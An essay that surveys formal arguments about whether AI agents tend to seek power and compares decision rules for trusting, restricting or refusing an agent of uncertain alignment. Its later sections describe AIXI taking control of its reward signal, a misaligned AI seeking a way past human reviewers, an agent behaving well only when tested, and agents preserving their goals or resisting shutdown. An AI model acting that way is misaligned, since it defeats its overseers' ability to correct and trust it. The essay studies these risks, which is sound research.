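Bostrom infers that because certain things would be useful to most agents, most agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow objects to this inference in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He replies that a billion dollars might be useful to him, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because it would take too much time and he might fail. To predict whether an agent will seek power, an observer has to compare the power with whatever the agent would give up for it. Some people answer that a superintelligence would give up very little. But how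 much it gives up depends on what it wants, so this answer already assumes something about its desires.

### The best of four outcomes

Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons. The left button leads to a single outcome, and the right button lets the agent choose among three others. The observer has no idea what the agent wants, so they treat its utilities for the four outcomes as independent random draws from the same distribution, which is the principle of indifference applied to utility functions. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best. Three of the four are on the right, so the agent presses the right button with probability 3/4.

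The shape of the distribution makes no difference. Take any four different utilities, such as 10, 5, 3 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four outcomes. The 10 goes to the left button's single outcome in 6 of these and to one of the right button's three outcomes in 18. As long as the observer thinks all 24 are equally likely, the probability that the agent chooses the right button is 3/4. With n outcomes on the right and one on the left, it is n/(n + 1).

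*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved much more general results of this kind. The paper uses Markov decision processes, which model an agent moving between a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal agent collects as much reward as it can over time. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The paper proved that in many environments where something can shut down or destroy the agent, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. The proof uses a symmetry. Suppose the agent can go left or right, and the possibilities on the right contain a copy of those on the left. Then every reward function that favours going left has a counterpart, with the rewards swapped, that favours going right.

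They measure the power of a state s by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V(s) is the maximum total discounted reward an agent can collect starting from s. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for already being in s, and the factor in front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward. Suppose the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can move to any of three states and stay there has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. The probability of pressing the right button is also 3/4, because a fourth uniform draw falls below a number m with probability m.

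The tendency depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If γ is 0, the agent cares only about the next state. The right button leads first to a state where the agent makes its choice, and the left button leads straight to an outcome. Each of these two states is equally likely to have the higher reward, so the probability of pressing the right button falls to 1/2.

The power an observer assigns to a state also depends on what the observer already believes about the reward function. Turner and colleagues point out that an observer who is certain the agent wants only to reach a dead end would have to assign the highest power to that dead end.

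### Agents that do not optimise

Real agents are seldom optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) studies ways of making decisions other than optimal choice. In one example, Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can get either an apple or a cherry. If we assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the ghost, the apple and the cherry in every possible order, the ghost has the highest utility in two of the six cases and a fruit does in the other four.

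The argument also applies if the utility function is replaced with any setting that someone can adjust. A decision procedure is retargetable n times over if permuting each setting that leads to death produces n settings that lead to survival, and no two deadly settings share any of these counterparts. Among the permutations of any setting, those that lead to survival must therefore outnumber those that lead to death by at least n to one. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, moving down can be compared with four other first moves. For a procedure that takes the move with the highest immediate reward, the ratio is four to one.

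A procedure that picks one of Pac-Man's three outcomes at random is also retargetable, although it has no goals. So is one that takes a number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man to the ghost only if the number is 1. A procedure that always chooses the ghost is not retargetable, because no setting changes its decision. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, since people can direct a useful general method towards many tasks.

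This kind of theorem concerns the proportion of settings that lead to an outcome, which equals the outcome's probability only if someone picks the setting at random. In the procedure with six numbers, five settings keep Pac-Man alive, but a player who wants him to die will enter 1 every time. Developers also choose reward functions for a purpose. As with the robot and its four doors, the count also depends on how the observer lists the outcomes. If we count three ways for the ghost to catch Pac-Man as separate outcomes and the two fruits as one, being caught is the best outcome under most utility functions.

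An earlier theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2016) concerns resources. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) describes their model as an environment divided into regions, where the agent decides how to distribute its resources. Fixed rules determine how each region changes and how resources used in one step produce new ones for the next.

Tarsney thinks the theorems in this literature give only limited support to Bostrom's thesis. The thesis covers a wide range of goals and situations, whereas the theorems assume particular kinds of situation and typically assume that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) went further, arguing, by Tarsney's account, that the theorems do not show what they are meant to show, and in particular that they give no strong support to fears of an AI catastrophe. The Pac-Man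 example is far from such a catastrophe, since his "power" is a choice between an apple and a cherry, and he takes it from nobody. To apply the theorem to people and AI systems, someone would have to show that a real decision, such as whether to obey an operator, has the same structure.

### Even odds between two acts

Gallow reached a different result with random goals. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. A "world" is a way that everything might turn out, and Sia's desires give each world a number. Gallow's observer treats these numbers as random, under three conditions:

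- The expected number is the same for every world.
- Each number is as likely to be a given amount above this average as the same amount below it.
- Learning the numbers for some worlds reveals nothing about the numbers for others.

Sia always chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Gallow proves that in a one-off choice between any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever Sia believes about their consequences. The proof subtracts the common average from the utility of each world, so that worlds Sia likes more than average have positive numbers and worlds Sia likes less have negative ones. Under the three conditions, any set of desires is as likely as the same set with every sign reversed. Reversing the signs also reverses Sia's preference between the two acts, so the two preferences are equally likely.

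With three or more acts, the probabilities can differ. Gallow focuses on decisions where a description of the world includes what Sia did, so two different acts can't lead to the same world. Suppose one act leads to a single world for certain, while each of two others could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability. Averaging over four worlds tends to cancel out the highs and lows, so the expected utilities of the two uncertain acts will usually be closer to the average. The certain act is therefore more likely to be the best of the three, and also more likely to be the worst. If the utilities of the worlds are normally distributed, the expected utilities of the uncertain acts have half the spread of the certain act's, and the certain act has about a 40% chance of being the best, compared with 30% for each of the others. In Gallow's example, three acts have probabilities of 38%, 33%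 and 29%, although any two of them would have even odds if the third weren't available.

He also shows that each of n acts has a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1) of being Sia's choice. An act beats any one rival with probability 1/2. If it has beaten one rival, it is probably a good act, so its chance of beating the next is at least 1/2. With three acts the minimum is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and with four it is 1/8. An observer can never rule out an act merely because few goals seem to favour it, though with ten acts the minimum is only 1/512.

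Gallow finds three biases in Sia's choices. One is towards acts that leave less to chance, as in the example above. He doubts that this bias favours the items on Bostrom's list, because an agent that makes itself more intelligent may find its own later choices harder to predict.

Sia would also be biased towards keeping its desires. Suppose that Sia will later choose between a and b, and that changing its desires now would make it choose a. If Sia keeps its desires, it can have the better of two worlds, "keep and get a" and "keep and get b". If it changes them, it gets the single world "change and get a". When the values Sia assigns to these three worlds all come from the same distribution, keeping is better two times in three. This bias is the only item on Bostrom's list that Gallow's model supports directly.

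Sia is also more likely to make choices that leave more options later. For example, Sia might be offered one prize a day for ten days, and taking a prize ends the game. Sia takes the first prize in only one of the ten possible plans and starts by waiting in the other nine.

This last bias explains why Gallow's even odds are consistent with the three-in-four case. The even odds apply to acts whose consequences have fixed probabilities. Suppose the right button made a machine pick one of the three outcomes at random. Pressing it would be worth the average of the three utilities, and Sia would press it half the time. In the original case, Sia picks the outcome itself, so the button is worth the highest of the three utilities. The original case is also a choice among four complete plans, one for each outcome. Any two plans have even odds against each other, and each plan has a 1/4 probability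 of being the best, but three of the four begin with the right button.

A defender of Bostrom can reply that the even odds have little to do with instrumental goals. Agents pursue these goals to be in a better position for later choices, and no choices follow a one-off choice. Gallow answers that a position with more choices need not be more powerful or safer. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying, and that it gets the same choice again if it survives. Most plans begin with roulette, so if Sia's desires are random, it is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

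He adds that a bias toward an act can still leave that act very unlikely. Someone picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither.

### How much follows from ignorance

The even odds also depend on Gallow's second condition. In the version where the right button picks one of three outcomes at random, if exactly one of the four outcomes is worth 1 to the agent and the rest are worth 0, the agent presses the left button only when it gives the valuable outcome, which happens one time in four. If instead exactly one outcome is worth 0 and the rest are worth 1, the agent presses the left button whenever that button's outcome is worth 1, because the random pick is then worth only 2/3 on average. This happens three times in four. The observer is equally ignorant in both cases about which outcomes the agent likes.

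Tarsney tried to assume no more than ignorance justifies. His "random agent" maximises expected utility, and its utility function is drawn from a distribution with three properties. The distribution is symmetric, so swapping the utilities of any two outcomes leaves the probability unchanged. It is regular, so it gives every range of possible utilities some positive probability. And it is almost surely non-uniform, so the agent has zero probability of being indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney does not require the utilities to be independent or symmetric about an average.

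He then defines three strengths of instrumental convergence. Suppose a random agent chooses between two positions, one of which offers more of some kind of power. That kind of power is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more of it as the other, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to do so, and absolutely convergent if the probability is 1. Each condition must hold for every distribution with the three properties.

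A position offers the agent a set of lotteries, each of which gives every outcome a probability. In the simplest sense, power as inclusion, one position has more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones. Suppose that a machine will produce one of three outcomes, each with probability 1/3. In one position the agent can only watch, while in another it can either watch or move ten percentage points of probability from the first outcome to the second. An agent that prefers the second outcome to the first will choose the position with this control. Any other agent has no use for the control and picks between the positions at random. An agent with randomly chosen goals is therefore more likely than not to choose the control, but not certain to, so power as inclusion is strictly but not absolutely convergent.

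If the agent can instead move ten percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other, it can gain by moving them from its worst outcome to its best, unless it is indifferent between all three. The watching agent's only lottery lies in the interior of this new set of lotteries, so an agent with this control can move away from it in every direction. Tarsney proves that power as interiority is absolutely convergent, and points out that an agent will accept some risk to get it. If the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0, this control is worth 0.1 to the agent, so it has reason to accept a small enough chance of something bad.

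These results partly support the older arguments. A living agent can usually do nothing, which has much the same consequences as being dead, and it can also do other things, so survival offers more lotteries than death. Free information never reduces an agent's options, because the agent can ignore it. But real choices seldom fit the definitions, because taking one path usually rules out something available on another. Even the agent with two buttons gives up the left outcome when it presses the right button.

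Tarsney therefore also compares positions after relabelling the outcomes. If we rename the left outcome as one of those on the right, the right button offers everything the left one does and more. A random agent is always at least as likely to choose the set that is larger in this sense, but not always more likely. Suppose that going up gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while going down offers a choice between 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 and 1/6, 2/3, 1/6. Compared with going up, both of the options below move probability from the first outcome to the second, so only agents that prefer the second outcome will go down. A random agent is as likely to prefer the first, so it is no more likely to go down than up. Tarsney shows that a random agent is more likely to choose the larger set if the relabelled smaller set lies in the larger one's interior.

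### Removing an outcome or boosting one

We might hope for a single measure of power that ranks every position and always predicts which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Tarsney proves that none exists. With three outcomes, his proof compares two positions:

- Removal: the agent rules out one outcome, and the other two each get a probability of 1/2.
- Boosting: the agent picks one outcome to have a probability of 3/5, and the other two each get 1/5.

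An agent with utilities of 0, 1 and 1 will remove the bad outcome and get 1 for certain, because boosting a good one would give it an expected utility of only 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5. An agent with utilities of 1, 0 and 0 will boost the good outcome for an expected utility of 3/5, since removing a bad one would give it only 1/2.

| Utilities of the three outcomes | Removal | Boosting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
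| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 4/5 | removal |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 | boosting |

An observer could believe that nearly all agents follow the first pattern, with each outcome equally likely to be the bad one. If the observer also gives every other utility function a little probability, the observer's distribution has all three of Tarsney's properties, and a random agent will almost certainly choose removal. Another observer could believe the same about the second pattern and expect boosting. Any measure of power that ranks the two positions will be wrong for one of these observers.

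Tarsney describes the first kind of agent as easy to please and the second as hard to please. The first mainly wants protection from a few bad outcomes, and the second wants to make its rare favourites more likely. To predict the choice, the observer must know something about how satisfied the agent would be with the middle outcome, but need not know which outcome that is. If the best outcome is worth 1, the worst 0 and the middle one x, removal is worth (1 + x)/2 and boosting is worth 3/5 + x/5, so removal is better when x is more than 1/3. With independent uniform utilities this happens two times in three, but that figure comes from choosing a uniform distribution, not from ignorance of the agent's goals.

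The problem largely disappears if one position offers nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Suppose a third position lets the agent give any outcome a probability of 0.99, with 0.005 for each of the others. This position is worth 0.99 + 0.005x, which is always more than boosting is worth. It is also worth more than removal unless the middle outcome is worth about 99% as much as the best. Easily pleased and hard-to-please agents want different kinds of limited power, but nearly absolute power gives both almost everything they want.

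Whether an agent would seek such a position still depends on the risk of trying. Suppose an agent can live quietly, which is worth 0.9, or attempt a takeover, which is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The takeover is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 90%. If the quiet life were worth 0.2, the threshold would be 20%. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict relatively little about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful individuals cannot hope for absolute power and seeking it is usually risky. He leaves open how often an agent with random goals would take the risk when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it much worse off.

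He also points out that one agent can have power without taking it from another. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with anything the others suggested, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. They compete for power only when they want different things and won't defer to each other.

### What it means to promote a goal

Sharadin questions an earlier step in Bostrom's argument, the premise that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal, by asking what "promote" means. A natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires an alternative to compare the action with. Doing nothing can't always be that alternative, because doing nothing can itself promote a goal. If a job applicant will get the post as long as they don't follow up, doing nothing promotes their goal, yet it can't make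 success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin concludes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative.

A claim that something serves almost any goal can sound alarming but be harmless, depending on the alternative it is compared with. Almost whatever a man called Brett wants, he is more likely to get it by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. But he will probably never have to choose between the two, so this is no reason to avoid him. Similarly, extreme resources serve almost any goal better than no resources at all, but few agents will face only those options. The more worrying claim is that extreme resources serve almost any goal better than moderate ones, which Sharadin thinks is false. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and extreme wealth would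 hinder someone who wants to belong to the middle class.

On another account, an action promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the agent wants. This does not help Bostrom either, because a world in which an agent has more money but has counted no more grains of sand is no closer to one in which it has counted them all.

Some goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, have no natural end, so more resources are always useful. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most goals are like this. He also distinguishes having extreme resources from trying to get them, which is harder and can fail in worse ways.

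The models of Gallow and Tarsney compare the agent's actual options, so they do not depend on an account of promotion. Sharadin's point about the gum is also weaker for an agent that maximises its probability of success. A million dollars might help if the shop turned out to be closed, but it would raise that probability only slightly, and even a small drawback or risk could outweigh the gain.

### Keeping the same goals

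*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* sets out the usual argument that an agent that wants only to maximise its utility function will not take an action it foresees would alter that function, because it would then stop maximising the original one. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. They argue that it requires agents to take the means to the goals they have, so an agent that has abandoned a goal is not irrational for failing to pursue it.

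A critic in the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* adapts one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish. By the paper's reasoning, she would not be irrational on either day if she left the button alone, because on the first day she paints and on the second she no longer wants the wall to be blue. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* holds that rationality does not forbid her to set herself up to fail at a goal she will no longer have when she fails. The critic replies that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows she will not get one without pressing it. For the critic, the irrationality lies in refusing a necessary means, not in the later failure.

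An agent that judges its whole future by its present goal will usually protect that goal. But if it judges each later moment by whatever goal it will have then, it has a reason to adopt goals that are very easy to achieve. Southan replies that the paper does not assume the second kind of agent. He grants that keeping a goal normally makes achieving it more likely, and that AI systems might keep their goals for other reasons, such as their resemblance to humans. The paper denies only that dropping a goal is instrumentally irrational.

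This argument doesn't affect Gallow's two-in-three result, because that result is about agents that judge the future by their present desires. But even an agent of this kind might change its goal in some cases. Another commenter notes that a paperclip maximiser might do so if people would otherwise discover its goal and switch it off.

### Agents that are not maximisers

Gallow and Tarsney both assume that agents maximise expected utility. A common defence is that agents that don't can be made to lose for certain, so training or competition would eliminate them. For example, if someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, a trader can offer them a series of swaps for a penny each until they have their original drink and less money. Tarsney is sceptical of this defence and cites critical appraisals by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales. One difficulty is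 that an agent can avoid this loss without maximising anything, for instance by never paying for a drink it has already given up.

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem does not require the assumption, but to apply it the observer has to know that the agent's decisions are retargetable. An agent might also intrinsically dislike seeking power. Tarsney accepts that this would rule out absolute convergence, but suggests that the weaker tendencies could remain, because an observer who knows nothing about the agent has no more reason to expect it to dislike power than to love it.

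Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, doubts that an intelligent agent could be a maximiser. A chess player choosing among 30 moves on each of 60 turns would have to consider 30^60 sequences (about 4 × 10^88), and the real world offers far more possibilities. Animals can act without such a search because evolution has given them many separate values, such as a dislike of bitter tastes, that direct their attention to what matters. Heylighen argues that language models pick up human values in a similar way, from the same texts that give them their knowledge, so a model planning a paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material. He adds that an agent trying to eliminate every obstacle to its goal could not list them all, since they would include termites, rust and sunspots.

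This shows that no agent can maximise perfectly in a complicated world, but it doesn't rule out an agent pursuing power as a means. Chess programs beat every human without examining 10^88 sequences of moves. An agent can also benefit from resources without knowing every obstacle it might face. People save money because they can't foresee every emergency, and an agent that could foresee everything would have less need to save.

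Heylighen also claims that language models absorb human values. If he is right, their goals are far from random, though human texts describe plenty of people who want power. Experiments can test how language models behave when power would help them.

### Are an agent's goals like random draws?

None of the theorems shows that the goals of real agents resemble random draws. Gallow grants this only for the sake of argument, and thinks it fair to object that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any other particular thing. Tarsney says he has given no reason to think the goals of future AI systems are close to random. For Turner and colleagues, the distribution over reward functions can simply represent the observer's beliefs. Turner and Tadepalli also note that a trained agent does not necessarily pursue the reward its developers used to train it, so choosing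 that reward at random would not guarantee that the agent's goals were random.

Suppose the left button switches the agent off and the right one lets it carry on in any of three ways. An observer thinks there is a 90% chance that training has made the agent willing to be switched off, and otherwise treats its goals as random. The probability that it presses the right button is then 0.1 × 3/4, or 7.5%. If the observer instead thinks there is a 90% chance that training has made it determined to carry on, the probability is 0.9 + 0.1 × 3/4, or 97.5%. The 3/4 comes from the theorem, but the observer has to get the 90% from knowledge of the training.

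## Assuming the worst

An observer may have no figure like that 90%, or may not trust the one they have. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed maximin for decisions in which nobody can supply the probabilities. Suppose an observer can trust an agent with a job, restrict it to actions that a person has approved, or refuse to use it. The payoffs to the observer depend on whether the agent is benign or hostile:

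| Option | Benign agent | Hostile agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 10 | −100 |
| Restrict | 6 | −20 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

The worst results are −100 for trusting, −20 for restricting and 0 for refusing, so an observer who follows maximin refuses. An observer who gives the two possibilities even odds also refuses, because the expected value of trusting is then 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45 and that of restricting is −7.

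Maximin leaves out what the observer loses by being careful, so the observer would refuse even if trusting a benign agent were worth a million. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret, which takes this loss into account. The regret of an option is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff available in the same circumstances, and the observer picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The regrets for trusting, restricting and refusing are 0, 4 and 10 if the agent is benign, and 100, 20 and 0 if it is hostile. The largest regrets are therefore 100, 20 and 10, and the observer refuses again. But if trusting a benign agent were worth 30, the largest regrets would be 100, 24 and 30, and the observer would restrict the agent.

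Oddly, under minimax regret, the observer's choice can depend on an option they would never choose. Suppose the observer in the original example could also give the agent complete control, which is worth 25 if the agent is benign and −1,000 if it is hostile. The largest regret for refusing then rises to 25, while the largest regret for restricting stays at 20, so the observer now restricts the agent.

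If the observer assigns a single probability h to the agent being hostile, trusting is worth 10 − 110h and restricting is worth 6 − 26h. Trusting is best when h is below about 4.8%, restricting is best from there to about 23%, and refusing is best above that. Someone who thinks the probability is 2% will trust the agent.

### Ellsberg's urn and sets of priors

Many observers could not defend a probability of 2% over 5%, but would be sure that 50% is too high. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that suggest people treat this kind of uncertainty differently from ordinary risk. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball. Would you rather win $100 if it is red, or if it is black? And would you rather win $100 if it is red or yellow, or if it is black or yellow?

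Many people choose red in the first case and black or yellow in the second. No single probability distribution fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more probable than black, and the second, where yellow wins either way, implies the reverse.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that fits both. The person holds a set of priors, calculates the expected utility of each option under every prior, and judges the option by the lowest value. In the urn, the probability of black can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The lowest expected winnings are $33 for a bet on red and $0 for a bet on black. For the other two bets, they are $33 for red or yellow and $67 for black or yellow.

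Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms about preferences. One is that if you are indifferent between two bets, you should like letting a fair coin choose between them at least as much as either bet. A bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth nothing in the worst case, but if a coin chooses the colour, you win with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains.

Suppose our observer's set of priors puts the probability of hostility between 1% and 10%. The worst prior for both trusting and restricting is 10%. At that prior, trusting is worth −1, restricting is worth 3.4 and refusing is worth 0, so the observer restricts the agent. Only the upper end of the range matters here. If it were 4%, the observer would trust the agent, and if it were 25%, they would refuse. An observer with a single prior of 10% would make the same choice. The two approaches differ in Ellsberg's case because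 the worst prior depends on the bet. A bet on black does worst if there are no black balls, and a bet on red or yellow does worst if there are no yellow ones.

Other decision rules can also be used with a set of priors. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several. One of them, maximality, rules out an option only if some other option is better under every prior in the set. With the range of 1% to 10%, this excludes refusing but permits both trusting and restricting. An optimistic rule, which evaluates each option under its most favourable prior, favours trusting.

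### The uniform prior as a worst-case forecast

The uniform prior and the worst-case rule are two responses to ignorance, and they give the same forecast under logarithmic scoring. A forecaster who gave probability q to the outcome that occurs loses −log q. If there are n possible outcomes, a uniform forecast always loses log n. The probabilities in any other forecast also add up to 1, so at least one of them is below 1/n. If that outcome occurs, the forecaster loses more than log n. The uniform forecast therefore has the smallest possible worst-case loss.

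For the robot with four doors, a uniform forecast has a loss of 1.39 whichever door the robot uses. A forecast that gives the fourth door a probability of only 0.1 has a loss of 2.30 if the robot uses that door.

A more general theorem covers observers who know something. It assumes that the set of distributions that fit what they know is closed and convex, meaning it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. Under broad conditions, the distribution in this set with the highest entropy is also the forecast with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, trace this result to Flemming Topsøe's work in 1979 and extend it to other kinds of loss.

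The die with an average of 4.5 shows why it holds. In the maximum-entropy forecast, each number is about 1.45 times as probable as the one before, so the loss falls by the same amount, log 1.45, with each step from one to six. The expected loss therefore depends only on the average, and it is 1.61 under every distribution with an average of 4.5. No other forecast can guarantee 1.61, because any other forecast has a higher expected loss if the die follows the maximum-entropy distribution. Expected logarithmic loss is lowest when the forecast matches the true probabilities. The uniform forecast, which ignores the known average, always loses 1.79.

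The theorem does not show that assuming even odds is cautious for every decision. Logarithmic scoring treats all outcomes alike, but wrongly trusting a hostile agent and wrongly refusing a benign one can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose the observer would lose only 5 by trusting a hostile agent and 2 by restricting it. At even odds, trusting is worth 2.5, restricting 2 and refusing 0, so the observer trusts the agent, whereas an observer following maximin still refuses.

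Grünwald and Dawid deal with this by giving each decision problem its own version of entropy, which is the lowest expected loss that someone who knew the distribution could achieve. The worst-case choice is then a best response to the distribution that maximises this entropy. In the version of our example with the smaller loss, even the best option has an expected value of zero once the probability of hostility reaches 75%, so a cautious observer acts as if it were at least that high. With the original payoffs, this happens at about 23%. Assuming even odds led to the same choice as maximin only because 50% is above 23%. Grünwald and Dawid recommend neither maximum entropy nor worst-case rules, and they warn that maximum entropy can conflict with ordinary Bayesian updating.

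### When something is searching for the worst case

Assuming the worst is easier to justify when something is searching for the worst case. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue by Yudkowsky, gives an example from computer security. A program accepts a kilobyte of input, and 10^100 of the roughly 10^2400 possible inputs make it misbehave. At a billion random inputs per second, none of the bad ones would turn up before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program may find one. Similarly, large rings are rare in ordinary games of Go, but the program that beat KataGo produced them deliberately.

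The dialogue distinguishes a security mindset from "ordinary paranoia", which means thinking of attacks and blocking them. An ordinarily paranoid programmer encrypts the password file and hides the key. A programmer with a security mindset worries about relying on nobody finding the key, so they store only an irreversibly scrambled version of each password, which the system can use to check a login without recovering the password.

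Yudkowsky applied this in a conversation about whether an AI system might improve dramatically overnight. When the other person said it was unlikely, Yudkowsky replied that a system's safety should not depend on that guess. The developers could have the system measure its own improvement and, if it passes a limit, pause until a programmer has checked it. He also prefers limiting an AI system to approved methods over forbidding a list of dangerous ones. An observer who restricts an agent this way relies less on having thought of everything it might do.

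Arbital's *AI safety mindset* grants that a capable AI system will not be an adversary if everything goes right, but argues that powerful optimisation can produce failures like those an adversary would cause. Its main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises a reward signal. Marcus Hutter, who designed AIXI, imagined people training it by controlling the reward. His student Nick Hay and colleagues pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by taking control of the signal. This would not be a malfunction, because AIXI is designed only to maximise reward.

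Suppose an agent has a hundred plans, and the observer would lose 100 points from one of them and gain 10 from any of the others. An opponent always picks the harmful plan. An agent with unrelated goals that finds all the plans equally good picks it one time in a hundred, so the observer gains an average of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9 points by trusting it. But if the harmful plan gives the agent even slightly more of what it wants than the others do, an agent that is good enough at searching will pick it every time. The observer therefore needs to know whether harmful plans tend to be good for the agent. In chess they always are, because one player's win is the other's loss. In other settings, treating an agent with unrelated goals as an opponent can greatly overstate the danger.

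In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris distinguishes several reasons for planning around bad cases. If a misaligned AI system is looking for a way past ten human reviewers, blocking some of its strategies achieves little, because it can use another. Shlegeris therefore rejects the argument that things will probably be fine because only a small fraction of an AI system's possible actions would be disastrous. Training is different, because the training algorithm is not trying to produce a dangerous system. The risk there depends on how common dangerous systems are among those it might produce, rather than on whether any exist. If half of them are safe, there is a 50% chance of getting a safe one.

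Other reasons for assuming the worst don't depend on it being likely. Cryptographers assume that someone reads every message, though usually nobody does, because a method that works under that assumption also works in easier cases. Shlegeris also mentions plans that fail if any one of about a hundred unlikely things goes wrong. If each had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did, so it could be worth preventing them all. His colleague Mary Phuong suggests asking separately when we should believe that things will go badly and when we should focus on the cases where they do.

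### Infra-Bayesianism

A Bayesian observer normally needs the truth, or something close to it, to be among the hypotheses they consider. An observer who cannot model an agent cannot meet this condition. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes how this condition can fail even between equals. Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against every strategy in the class may not belong to the class itself. If both players use such strategies, at least one of them is facing an opponent they considered impossible.

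Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to deal with such cases. Its hypotheses can be incomplete, such as the hypothesis that every second digit in a sequence is 0, with no claim about the rest. Such a hypothesis corresponds to a set of probability distributions. For each option, the observer works out the lowest expected utility it could have under each hypothesis, then averages these values using ordinary probabilities for the hypotheses. The observer picks the option with the highest average.

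Suppose the observer is 90% confident that the agent's training worked, in which case the probability of hostility is between 0 and 2%. The remaining 10% goes to a hypothesis that allows any probability of hostility. Under the first hypothesis, trusting the agent is worth at least 7.8 and restricting it at least 5.48. Under the second, they are worth −100 and −20 in the worst case. Weighting these minimum values by the observer's confidence gives about −3 for trusting and 2.9 for restricting. Refusing is worth 0, so the observer restricts the agent.

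Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) illustrates the case for this approach with a bet. Omega, an excellent predictor, has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and asks Bob one of them. If he bets, he wins $1.10 for a correct answer and loses $1 for a wrong one. Bob thinks he has a 1/2 chance of being right, so he accepts. But Omega asks a question he will get wrong if there is one. Bob wins only when he would get both questions right, which happens a quarter of the time, so on average he loses about 48 cents (1/4 × 1.10 − 3/4 × 1). Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, considers a set of probability distributions over which question Omega will ask, rather than a single one. Every way of betting loses money on average under at least one of them, so she declines.

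Bob's mistake was to assume that the choice of question didn't depend on how he would answer. A Bayesian who took Omega's predictions into account would decline too. Ingrid's advantage is that she doesn't need to work out how Omega chooses.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested simple versions of both approaches. Their programs repeatedly chose between two levers, one of which paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying lever also occasionally cost 1,000. The Bayesian program started with a probability that the world was risky, whereas the infra-Bayesian one assumed the worse of the two possibilities. The table shows how far each program typically fell short of the best strategy for someone who knew the true world:

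| Risky worlds | Bayesian's initial probability of risk | Bayesian's median shortfall | Infra-Bayesian's median shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

In the second row, the Bayesian program suffered the large loss in 65% of runs and the infra-Bayesian program in 4%. Caution protected the infra-Bayesian program against a badly wrong prior, but made it perform worse than the Bayesian program when the world was mostly safe and the Bayesian program's prior reflected that. An observer still has to judge which error they are more likely to make.

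Caution can also prevent learning. In another test, the first lever's chance of winning was between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second's was between 0.4 and 0.8, and both chances could change every round. The infra-Bayesian program always used the second lever, however often the first would have won. This choice makes sense if someone is using early wins as bait, just as an agent might behave well only when tested. Otherwise, it can waste useful evidence.

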